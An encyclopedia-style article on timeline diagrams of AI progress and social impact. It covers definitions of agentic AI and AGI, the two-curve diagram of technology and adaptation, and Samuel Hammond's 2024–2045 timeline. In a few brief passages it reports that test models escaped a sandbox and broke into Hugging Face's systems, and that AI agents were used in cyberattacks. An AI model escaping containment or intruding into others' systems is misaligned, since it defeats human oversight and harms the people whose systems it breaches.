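# Timeline diagrams of AI capabilities and their social impacts

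## What a timeline of AI capabilities and impacts shows

A timeline diagram of AI capabilities and impacts shows stages in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) on a time axis, together with their expected effects on society, such as lost jobs or court backlogs. Researchers, essayists and government offices have all published such diagrams. Some consist of two hand-drawn curves, some extend a chart of measurements into the future, and a few are mostly month-by-month prose. People who draft laws or plan school curricula can use them to estimate what is coming, when, and how long they have to prepare.

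The parts are easiest to see in an invented example:

```
Year            2023      2026      2029      2032      2035
                |---------|---------|---------|---------|
Capability      generative| agentic | general ---------->
Social effects     fraud, fakes| office layoffs | weaker tax base
Governance             ########
```

Each effect follows its capability by one to four years. The shaded band shows when a government could still prepare for the office layoffs, from 2025, when officials can first see them coming, to mid-2027, when they start. None of this is based on data, although the ruled axis makes it look measured.

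Anyone who draws such a diagram has to decide what the vertical axis measures, where each stage begins, what connects a capability to an impact, and how to show uncertainty. In the example, the vertical axis measures nothing, and the rows are stacked only for legibility. Other diagrams use a quantity, such as a test score or the length of task that an AI system can finish, or a rating based on judgement. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for instance, scores each of its main uncertainties from 1 to 5. A steep line shows how fast something grew if the axis is measured, but only that the author expects fast growth if it isn't.

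The connection between rows is easier to overlook. Agentic AI leads to office layoffs only if firms buy the systems, rearrange work around them, and then choose to cut staff rather than produce more with the same people. A timeline that places "agentic" above "office layoffs" leaves out these steps, so readers may assume that one directly causes the other. In an earlier set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science included job losses in its measure of adoption. It separated them in 2026 to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how that use affects jobs. Two of its new scenarios share the same level of capability, but labour markets adapt in one and AI displaces workers on a large scale in the other.

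The example shows no uncertainty. Its vertical bars place the start of the agentic stage at exactly 2026. A more careful author might draw a band that widens with time, several curves, or a range of years for each boundary.

### Where the stages begin

Generative AI produces content such as text, images or code in response to a prompt. Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps, using tools with limited supervision. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, illustrate the difference with holiday planning. A generative system can propose an itinerary, while an agentic one can also make the bookings and check that they don't clash with the traveller's other plans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the last stage in the example timeline, is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, though many authors define it differently.

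The change from generative to agentic AI is gradual. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) traces agentic AI back to generative models such as GPT-3, a text generator from 2020 that already showed basic reasoning and some ability to use tools. Later systems strengthened both abilities and added memory and software that coordinates the model with its tools. These agents still have a generative model at their core, so agentic AI does not replace generative AI. Agentic AI spans three levels on Schneider's scale of autonomy, from managing multi-step tasks under human oversight to deciding independently.

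Nor do the companies that build agents agree on what one is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set two definitions side by side. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"; its rival Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's wording concerns what the user gets, and Anthropic's concerns who is steering. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree along five dimensions:

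- interaction with an environment
- learning and adaptation
- autonomy
- goal-directed behaviour
- coherence over time

A system can be far along one of these and barely started on another, so an author who dates the agentic stage from the first use of tools will put it years earlier than one who dates it from the first systems that adapt as they work. Governments also have difficulty defining agentic AI. Raji and Bashir note that Singapore conceded in its January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI that there is no consensus on what defines an agent.

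The best-known ladder of stages came from OpenAI. The company showed it to staff on 9 July 2024, according to PYMNTS, a business news site, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. It had five levels:

1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can spend several days acting for a user.
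4. Innovators, which aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which do the work of a whole organisation.

At the time, OpenAI placed itself on the first level, close to the second. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the list left out AGI, the company's declared aim, and did not make clear whether it belonged at level four, level five or beyond. She contrasted the scale with one that Google DeepMind researchers had published in 2023, which grades performance from "emerging" to "superhuman" and has no level for the work of an organisation.

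Another weakness of OpenAI's ladder as a time axis is that its levels do not lie on one scale. Level two concerns the difficulty of a problem, level three the ability to act over days, and level five the size of the job. Progress need not come in that order. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test for agents; both figures appear in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Scores on different tests are not strictly comparable, but a model that passes nearly all of an advanced mathematics test and fails two-fifths of a test for agents is hard to place on a ladder where agents come before innovators.

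The general stage has the least settled border of all. Three kinds of definition compete.

- **Work.** OpenAI's charter of 2018 speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- **Cognition.** Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and test for it with tasks adapted from human psychometrics.
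- **Economic results.** The overview in METR's *AGI*, by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes definitions that set the mark at $100 billion in profits or at 10% annual growth in world output.

Hendrycks and colleagues turn their definition of AGI into a percentage, with ten cognitive domains worth ten points each and 100% meaning AGI. In October 2025 they gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none in the long-term storage of new memories. A single curve of "general capability" would show the 57% but not these differences between domains. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy, so the row of social effects would need other data.

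The launch of Astra showed how hard it is to date a stage that has no agreed boundary. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to judge whether the model met the definition, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Even a named test might not have settled the matter. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

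Other specialists date AGI earlier or have not yet set a date. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser's September 2026 survey of the dispute, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, had been working with Astra and still found that it lacked a creative spark. Musser attributes the disagreement to people conflating the breadth of a system's abilities with their level. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at a narrow task, while the early language models had broad abilities but were not very good. A timeline with a single row of stages can show only one of these dimensions.

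### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, a date for it could mean three different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes them. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability. Societal transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states at a significant scale.

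Sarma and colleagues use the distinction to reconcile two forecasts that seem to conflict. A computer scientist predicts "AGI by 2030", and an economist predicts no major labour impact until 2045. Both can be right. In one scenario, a laboratory finishes a system in 2030 that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, so the computer scientist's forecast is correct. The laboratory then spends a year on safety tests and sells access to a few customers at a high price. Banks and hospitals wait for their regulators and insurers before adopting the system, and at first they fit it into existing jobs. They redesign the work itself only after years of this, and the major impact on employment comes in 2045.

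A gap of fifteen years would not be unusual by historical standards. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity arrived two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads almost instantly over the internet and a capable enough system might help with its own introduction. They also cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. That figure is good evidence of fast deployment but weaker evidence of fast transformation, since trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a hospital around one.

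Whether the predictions can be reconciled also depends on how the computer scientist defines AGI. If AGI means 10% annual growth in the world economy, then "AGI by 2030" is already a prediction of transformation, and it is very hard to reconcile with a labour market that shows no major effect for another fifteen years. Such a definition makes the first and third dates the same. Wording also matters in surveys of AI researchers, where the median dates for machines that *can* do people's work and for the full automation of labour are decades apart.

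Some impacts occur before deployment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A timeline should therefore place some effects directly under the date a capability first exists, and others, such as changes in employment, much later.

### Forecasts, scenarios and schematic diagrams

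Two authors can draw the same curve and mean different things by it. One may be giving a forecast, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, such as a 50% chance of some event by 2035. A forecaster who makes many such statements can be scored by checking, for example, whether about half of the events given a 50% chance happen.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. Climate researchers have long used the term this way. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, defines a scenario as "one alternative image of how the future can unfold" and distinguishes it from a forecast, which it defines as a projection that someone has called "most likely". The Government Office for Science likewise offers its five scenarios for 2030 as tools for testing policies and does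 not assess their likelihood. Given that purpose, it is fairer to criticise a scenario for contradicting itself, or the set for omitting a future that ministers badly needed to prepare for, than to object that one of the five did not come true.

A schematic diagram commits its author to even less, because it shows the order, direction or rough timing of changes without plotting measured values on every axis. One familiar example is the consultancy Gartner's hype cycle, which The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* traces to the analyst Jackie Fenn in 1995. In it, expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a trough and later recover. The vertical axis is labelled "expectations" but has no units, so a reader can check whether the peak came before the trough but not how high it was. The invented diagram at the start of this section is also schematic,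 but it includes years. Years encourage people to read a sketch as a forecast, and an author who includes them without saying how certain they are has only partly guarded against that.

In practice, the categories are not always kept separate. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use even genuine forecasts of AGI as if they were scenarios. They argue that defence planners consider whether a war is plausible and how much damage it would do, and prepare for it without waiting for agreement on its probability. This is sensible advice for contingency planning, but a forecast used this way can still turn out to be right or wrong.

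### The governance window

The shaded band in the invented diagram stands for a governance window, the time between when people can foresee an impact well enough to act on it and when action can no longer prevent it. After the window closes, a government can still compensate the people harmed or repair some of the damage.

Placing either edge takes judgement. The opening edge depends on who has to be convinced, because a specialist may accept a laboratory result as sufficient warning years before a parliament does. The closing edge depends on the kind of impact. For a model that could escape from its developer's computers, it falls before the capability exists or very soon after. For job losses, it comes later. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that safety and security measures should respond to what systems can do, while labour and education policy can follow observed changes in the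 economy.

Whether a window is long enough depends on the lead time of the planned response, which is the time it takes to prepare a law, institution or safeguard and put it into effect. Two years may be ample for a company's internal security rule but too short for a treaty.

People's sense of the window also depends on how they define AGI. In 2024, RAND ran exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of AGI. The participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

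## The two-curve diagram: technology and human adaptation

The simplest diagram of technology and society has two lines, a steep one for how fast technology changes and a flatter one for how fast people adjust. Astro Teller, the head of Google's research laboratory X, drew the best-known version on a whiteboard for Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, who printed it in his 2016 book *Thank You for Being Late*. Friedman explained the drawing in a talk that December, and the Brookings Institution's transcript of the talk has the same title as the book (2016).

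Teller began with a gently rising line for the average rate at which people and societies adapt to change. The second line stood for technology, or for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This line stays low through the Middle Ages, when a century could pass without much change in daily life, and then "goes straight north". Teller marked the present just past the point where the lines cross, with a small diamond and the words "We are here". On this view, technology already changes faster than the average person or society can adapt.

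He then added a dotted line, labelled "Learning faster and governing smarter", to show adaptation rising towards technology. In a passage reproduced in Service Science's *Book*, a page of extracts, Teller told Friedman that the only adequate response was to increase society's ability to adapt. He did not want to slow technology down or give up on regulation. Friedman gave the telecoms company AT&T as one example in a second talk, the Carnegie Council's *Thank You for Being Late* (2017). AT&T told its staff each year which skills they would need, showed each of them which ones they lacked, and paid up to $8,500 a year for courses they took in their own time.

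Azeem Azhar, a British writer and technology investor, named the space between the two lines the "exponential gap" in his 2021 book *Exponential*. In his version, the technology curve keeps steepening while institutions follow a straight line. He counts habits and norms as institutions, along with governments and companies. His everyday example is whether teenagers may use their phones at dinner, which families still haven't settled.

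Azhar supports his steep curve with more data than Teller did. In *Exponential Gap*, a talk to software executives, he defines an exponential technology as one that gets at least 10% better for its price every year, for decades. He puts the improvement at about 44% a year for computing and 29% for 3D printing, and finds similar trends in biology and energy. He has no such figures for institutions. In a May 2022 talk in Cambridge, recorded in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Azeem Azhar* (2022), he said their line was "practically flat" to anyone who had watched the US Congress question Mark Zuckerberg.

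### The case for the picture

Institutions change slowly, often for good reasons. A new law needs drafting, consultation and votes, and sometimes court rulings to settle what it requires. A school system that adds a subject has to write a curriculum and train teachers, and the first children to study it from the beginning may not leave school for another decade. Companies are slow too. According to economic research cited by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger, steam engines and semiconductors, like electricity in American factories, took a long time to pay off fully. Azhar adds that institutions are useful partly because they are stable, and that one that changed every day would be a fad.

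One embarrassing result is that the Brexit trade deal of 2020 described Netscape Communicator as a "modern email software package", although Open Forum points out that it had been defunct since 1997. The problem is more serious in competition law. Azhar notes that this law traditionally treats rising prices or declining innovation as signs of harm to consumers, which makes it hard to apply to a dominant company that gives its product away.

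Friedman's book supposes that society needs roughly ten to fifteen years to understand a new technology and write laws for it, while the technology may come and go in five to seven. On those figures, the law arrives three to ten years after the technology has disappeared.

The diagram shows a pattern in outdated laws that can look like separate oversights, which suggests that governments need faster procedures as well as better individual laws. That point is useful to make to a legislature, which explains why the diagram has spread to AI policy. The HKS Student Policy Review's *Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth*, for instance, describes AI as accelerating along exponential curves faster than institutions can plausibly adapt.

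### Where the lines cross

Saying that technology has overtaken adaptation requires measuring both in the same unit, and neither Teller nor Azhar offers one. When Friedman's book came out, Gizmodo's *I Swear to God This Is a Real Graph* criticized it for not defining technology, its rate of change, or human adaptability. A later version of the diagram, in *Adaptation Advantage* (2020), labels the vertical axis only "Change".

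Suppose technology starts at 1 and doubles every two years, so that its level after t years is 2^(t/2), while the level of adaptation is 10 + 2t. The two curves cross after about 9.8 years, when both are at roughly 29.5.

But the 10 and the 2 are in arbitrary units. If we use units half the size, every number for adaptation doubles and the line becomes 20 + 4t. It now crosses the technology curve after about 12.2 years, though nothing in the world has changed. Other units give other dates:

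| Size of the unit of adaptation | Adaptation line | Lines cross after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as large | 1 + 0.2t | 0 years |
| As first drawn | 10 + 2t | 9.8 years |
| Half as large | 20 + 4t | 12.2 years |
| A tenth as large | 100 + 20t | 17.6 years |

It is like asking whether a five-year-old's age is greater than her height. In metres it is, and in inches it isn't.

Whatever the units, an exponential growth curve eventually overtakes every straight line, so if Teller and Azhar have the two shapes right, the curves will cross at some point. The shapes alone don't show whether they have already crossed, and they give little indication of when a future crossing would happen. For example, at Azhar's minimum growth rate of 10% a year, a technology curve that starts at 1 takes about 49 years to catch up with an adaptation line of 10 + 2t, where t is the number of years.

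The calculation also raises a problem for Teller's remedy. If society became twice as good at adapting at every date, its line would again be 20 + 4t, so a huge reform of schools and government would gain about two and a half years. Friedman's book quotes a better answer, that "a compounding problem" needs "a compounding solution". Adaptation would also have to grow exponentially, so Teller's dotted line would have to curve upwards.

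It is also unclear whether the lines show levels or speeds. Friedman calls the flat line a rate of adaptation, but his example for the other line is Moore's law, which describes a level (how many transistors fit on a chip). In the example above, technology starts to rise faster than adaptation after 5.1 years but doesn't overtake it until 9.8 years. Someone who says that change is now outpacing us could mean either of these.

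### The bend in the curve

Teller's technology line appears to run flat for centuries and then turn sharply upwards. On an exponential curve, the position of such a bend depends on where the chart stops, because the curve has no actual turning point. The curve 2^(t/2), for example, doubles every two years throughout, but it reaches a tenth of its final height around year 13 on a 20-year chart and around year 33 on a 40-year chart. However long the chart is, the steep part is the last six or seven years, so growth always appears to have taken off recently on a chart that ends in the present.

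A logarithmic axis removes the illusion that any year on the technology curve is special. Equal distances on this axis represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. The technology curve becomes a straight line because it doubles every two years, while the adaptation line, 10 + 2t, becomes a curve that gradually flattens. They still cross at 9.8 years, since changing the axis doesn't change which number is larger.

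Friedman nevertheless dates the take-off to 2007, the year of the first iPhone, and says it may prove the greatest technological "inflection point" since the printing press. A logarithmic chart could test this, because a change of pace would appear as a change of slope. It might show an acceleration in genome sequencing, since Friedman says the cost of sequencing a human genome fell far more steeply from 2007. But it would show a slowdown in his main example, Moore's law. He mentioned at the Carnegie Council that the doubling time had lengthened from 24 months to nearly 30, which means that growth had slowed from about 41% a year to 32%.

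More transistors do not necessarily give people more to adapt to, either. Azhar says he has nearly a trillion of them in a desk drawer, in old phones and laptops that he keeps as backups but never uses. If each doubling of computing power disrupts life about as much as the last, the burden on society grows linearly while the number of transistors grows exponentially.

### Curry's objection

The futurist Andrew Curry doubts that the steep curve stays steep. In *We should beware "the lure of the exponential"*, a response to another newsletter's summary of Azhar's thesis, Curry (2021) argues that most technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth accelerates up to a midpoint and then slows. Markets fill up, the side effects of fast growth provoke a reaction, and regulation then catches up. Curry thought this was already happening to the technology giants, whose monopolies had suddenly become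 a political issue.

If technology follows an S-curve, the gap eventually closes even if nobody speeds up adaptation. For example, if technology starts as before but levels off at 100, it overtakes the adaptation line, 10 + 2t, after about 11 years, and adaptation catches up in year 45. The gap could still do a lot of damage in those 34 years.

Curry and Azhar both build on Wright's law, a pattern the engineer Theodore Wright found in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. Each time the total number of aircraft ever built doubled, the cost of making one fell by about 15%. Azhar attributes the continuing fall in prices to this learning by doing. Curry stresses that the doublings get harder. At Wright's rate, halving the cost takes about 19 times as much total production, and halving it again takes 19 times as much as that. Costs fall exponentially over time only while production grows exponentially,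 and Curry says that at some point "you run out of scale".

Azhar did not answer Curry directly in Cambridge, but he has dealt with a similar argument, that Moore's law is coming to an end. He told the software executives that people had been saying so for at least 15 years. If engineers can no longer shrink transistors, he expects the industry to find more computing power elsewhere, in specialised chips, cloud computing or eventually quantum computers, with one S-curve taking over from another. He accepts that a technology's spread has natural limits, because there are only so many companies and people to adopt it.

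In Cambridge, an audience member asked whether to speed up institutions or slow down technology. Azhar thought technology's growth would be hard to slow, because knowledge can't be taken back and a country that held out would lose to its competitors. But he admitted a "weakness of showing it as a line". The line shows technology's speed but not its direction, which people can influence through their values and the stories they tell. He recommended designing institutions to allow for change, for example through regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try new products while it learns about the risks.

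Curry is surely right that nothing grows exponentially forever. But this is of limited use to a government, because he gives no date for the slowdown, and a five-year policy could fall entirely within the steep part of the curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that anyone who says the AI trend will flatten before it reaches some worrying level should explain what will stop it. By the essay's rough calculation, someone who knew nothing else about the trend should put only a 22% chance on its ending within two years.

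Curry's other argument, which he borrows from the writer Stewart Brand, holds up better. Brand divides civilisation into layers that change at different speeds. In his account, fashion and business change quickly and try things out, while government and culture are meant to change slowly and keep what works. The distance between the two curves is therefore a poor measure of harm, since some of it is the normal difference in speed between technology and institutions.

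### Finding a unit for adaptation

The most obvious way to measure adaptation is by how long it takes. In Roots of Progress' *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?*, Jason Crawford compares two industrial poisons that destroyed workers' jaws. Matches made with white phosphorus appeared in 1830, and widespread bans came only in 1912, 82 years later. Radium paint, used on watch dials from about 1914, was gone by 1970 at the latest, after 56 years at most. Crawford concludes that societies have become faster at adapting, because science detects problems sooner and news of them travels further. He warns that he thought of his examples off the top of his head and may have picked ones that support his conclusion. He also counts from when each product was introduced, so his figures don't show how much of the delay came from slow science and how much from slow lawmaking.

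If Crawford is right, technology itself lifts the lower line. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) summarizes the opposite view, held by the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, that rapid change causes institutions to stall, a condition he calls "frenetic standstill". Two independently drawn lines can't represent either theory, because in both, technology affects the lower line.

Surveys are another option. Fortune's *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now* (2017) reports a survey in which 53% of people worldwide said that business and industry were changing too fast. Asking that question every year could show a trend in how people feel, but not whether courts and schools are coping.

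Adoption figures are hard to assign to either curve, because buying a television, for example, is both a technological change and an adaptation to one. Azhar cites the rapid spread of recent inventions through American homes as evidence that technology is speeding up. Gizmodo cites television, which went from 8% of American households in 1950 to 59% in 1954, as evidence that people have long been able to absorb new things quickly.

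AT&T's training scheme comes closer to giving the diagram's two lines a shared unit. The company could count the skills a job required and the skills its employees had, and the distance between the lines would be the number of missing skills. Courts could similarly plot the cases they receive and the cases they decide each year. The backlog starts to grow when the first number overtakes the second. Counting in hundreds of cases would shrink both lines equally, so they would still cross in the same year.

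## Samuel Hammond's timeline of AI and institutional change, 2024 to 2040

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, expects AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm American courts between 2032 and 2035. The prediction comes from a timeline in Part III of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays whose title borrows Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Hammond wrote the timeline in prose and divided it into five periods. For each, he describes what AI can do and what then happens to jobs, markets and public bodies.

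| Period | Capability assumed | Effect on society | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | Language models that do routine office work; weak AI agents | Synthetic content fills the internet; firms cut office staff; intelligent malware spreads | Text and code cost almost nothing to produce, so websites shut out bots and states seize infrastructure |
| 2028–2031 | Human-level AI on most tasks by 2029, expensive at first | Knowledge workers lose jobs; a few stars earn most of the money; Congress panics | AI learns a job by watching a worker, so firms needn't redesign the job |
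| 2032–2035 | Teams of AI agents that let three people run a multi-billion-dollar company | Courts and regulators fall behind; tax revenue drops; private arbitration and safety certification grow | Agents sue and trade faster than officials can keep up, and AI monitoring costs less than inspectors |
| 2036–2039 | General-purpose robots | Automation reaches manual work; families leave state schools; neighbourhoods run their own surveillance | Goods get cheaper while teaching and policing get dearer, so local services decline |
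| 2040 onward | Very cheap computing, then superintelligence around 2045 | The United States breaks into self-governing cities and lawless areas | Cities turn themselves into companies to pay for security |

Hammond calls the result "techno-feudalist". People get security, schooling and justice from private organisations and accept their rules on entry, much as passengers accept searches at an airport. In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Gus Docker, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, he said he meant the word as a description and that some people would prefer such a world.

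The story ends just before 2045, with engineers about to switch on a superintelligent system and nobody able to stop them. Hammond cares about the order of events because the AI of the 2030s, even if it is not a catastrophe, could weaken the institutions that people will need when a more dangerous system arrives.

### How lower costs could shrink a government

Hammond takes his mechanism from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why companies exist when they could buy everything from contractors. Coase answered that finding a contractor, agreeing on terms and checking the work all cost money. When these transaction costs are high, a company does the work itself.

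In Part II of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. A factory could in principle negotiate with everyone who breathes its smoke, but having a government tax the pollution is much cheaper. If AI agents could find all those people, reach a deal with them and enforce it at almost no cost, one reason for the tax would disappear.

Hammond's main example is ride-sharing. City commissions used to control taxi quality through licences and exams. Uber and Lyft cut search costs by matching riders with drivers through a phone app, bargaining costs by letting software set the fare, and monitoring costs by having riders and drivers rate each other. By Hammond's figures, taxis went from about 90% of trips in New York to about 10% in five years. He sees this as a small-scale regime change, from a public commission to competing private platforms.

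He expects the same to happen to other regulators. A US government inspector may visit a particular farm only once every few years, while a private certifier could install cameras that monitor the farm all day and flag any sneeze on the conveyor belt. Shoppers who trusted the certifier's label would have little need for the government's label.

Ride-sharing shows how fast customers can leave a regulated service, but it is a weaker example of a regulator being replaced. New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission still licenses Uber and Lyft drivers, who are subject to the city's rules as well as the platforms', and in 2018 the city capped new licences for their cars.

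Easier monitoring can also make a government bigger. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. They estimated the effect of better communication by comparing places that railways and telegraph lines reached at different times. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor officials far from Washington.

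Lower transaction costs could therefore favour either the state or its private rivals. Hammond's conclusion also depends on companies adopting AI much faster than governments do, and on constitutional rights keeping liberal governments from using the most intrusive kinds of monitoring. For example, if AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the Fifth Amendment would still let a defendant refuse the test, but an employer could secretly record a worker's face and run the test on the recording. American law restricts lie detectors at work, but Hammond thinks these restrictions would become unenforceable. He accepts that a stronger state might monopolise AI instead.

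### Where the year 2029 comes from

Hammond takes his date for human-level AI from the Direct Approach, a forecasting method by the research group Epoch AI. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) ask how much computing power it would take to train a model whose work an expert could not distinguish from a human's.

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's average error, or loss, follows a regular pattern:

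L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and researchers estimate the other values from experiments. E is the part of human writing that nobody could predict. The other two terms measure how far the model falls short of a perfect imitator, and they shrink as N and D grow. If that shortfall halves, a judge needs about twice as much text to tell the model from a person.

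For example, a typical scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long, and Epoch's central estimate is that human judges need 53 times as much text as an ideal judge. If an ideal judge needed about 105 tokens to tell a model's writing from a human's, a human expert would therefore need about a whole paper. The formula then gives the model size and amount of data needed to reach that level. This is a rough upper limit, because someone may find a more efficient way to get the same ability than imitating human text.

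Under this method, long tasks require an extremely large amount of computing power. With Epoch's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, multiplying both the parameters and the data by ten cuts the shortfall roughly in half, but takes about a hundred times as much computing power. Epoch's 80% range for the necessary length of text runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the top of that range requires over ten trillion times as much computing power as the bottom.

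Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates when the available computing power will exceed the requirement. It simulates many futures with different growth in spending, chip performance and the efficiency of algorithms, and records when this happens. Epoch calls the resulting AI transformative, meaning that it could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

In the October 2023 interview, Hammond gave the model's most likely year as 2029 and its median as 2036. His timeline uses 2029, although half of the simulated arrivals came after 2036. If he had used the median, the panic he predicts in Congress would have moved from 2028–2031 to 2035–2038.

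Epoch raised its estimates of growth in investment and algorithmic progress that month. A later version of the model has a median of 2029, which happens to match Hammond's date, but its 80% range runs from 2025 to 2084. Epoch warns that the model extrapolates trends and does not express its authors' overall view.

One check on the model used inputs from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the inputs from superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) implied a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance. Either the model leaves out important obstacles or the superforecasters had not worked out what their own inputs implied.

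Recent events support Hammond's date for AGI more than this history might suggest. In September 2026, three years before that date, the heads of leading AI companies were arguing that AGI had arrived. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### The other assumptions

Hammond allows very little time between capability and deployment. He expects a human-level system to watch someone work for an hour or two and then take over, without the company having to change its procedures. Older automation required expensive consultants and custom software. In the interview he predicted that AGI would probably arrive before the last fax machine disappeared. If adoption takes years, his dates for job losses will be too early even if his date for AGI is correct.

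In Hammond's timeline, robots arrive in 2036–2039, long after AI has transformed office work. Hammond thought robotics in 2023 resembled language research before large language models, when separate specialists worked on grammar, meaning and summarising. He expected a single general model to replace the equivalent specialities in robotics. But he told Docker that this might happen sooner than his timeline shows, and pointed to a robot dog that had learned to climb stairs and jump gaps after 10,000 simulated years of practice. If robots arrived earlier, manual and office workers would lose their jobs in the same few years, and local governments would lose most of the time the timeline gives them to prepare.

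The timeline also has alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, become easier as models grow. Hammond had three reasons:

- Language models already understand human concepts and context.
- Their internal representations seem to converge on ours.
- Research into how they work was making progress.

Docker objected that a model might say the right things without having learned the right goals. Hammond agreed that training on human feedback was not the same as alignment, and said he was partly imagining a future where alignment is easy so he could ask what could still go wrong. This is reasonable for a scenario, but it leaves out the more difficult case of a government facing failing institutions and uncontrollable AI at once. That case is harder to ignore now that OpenAI's test models have escaped, in July 2026.

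Finally, Hammond assumes that the US government changes "minimally or not at all", though in his timeline Congress requires safety tests for the most powerful models by about 2031 and passes some long-stalled reforms. He considers these measures too modest to prevent what follows.

### The first period so far

Hammond's first period runs to the end of 2027, so some of its predictions still have a year to come true. By December 2026 they stood as follows:

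| Prediction for 2024–2027 | Result so far |
|---|---|
| The vast majority of internet content becomes synthetic | Too vague to judge |
| AI automates much office work, with effects like the downsizing of the late 1990s | Partly borne out |
| AI agents leak onto the internet and spread as intelligent malware | Partly borne out |
| Platforms restrict access and users prove they are human | Partly borne out |
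| Countries rush to nationalise computing and telecoms | Not borne out |
| Science starts to accelerate | Borne out |

**Synthetic content.** Hammond doesn't say whether he means all content or only new content, or how to classify an article that a person wrote and AI edited. He also doesn't say whether a page counts equally if nobody reads it. A spam site with a million generated pages could decide the result if every page counts equally, but make no difference if pages are weighted by readership.

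**Office automation.** AI can clearly do useful office work. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite an experiment with over 750 management consultants in which AI increased the number of tasks they completed by 12.2% and the quality of their work by over 40%, but made their work worse on tasks beyond its abilities. The unemployment rate alone can't show whether a wave of downsizing like that of the 1990s has begun. US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, but it was about that low at the end of the 1990s too.

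**AI-run malware.** Hammond compared the malware he expected to the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself and disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. Attacks by AI agents did arrive within the period he gave. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security teams originally developed to test their own defences. One of these, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI found that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

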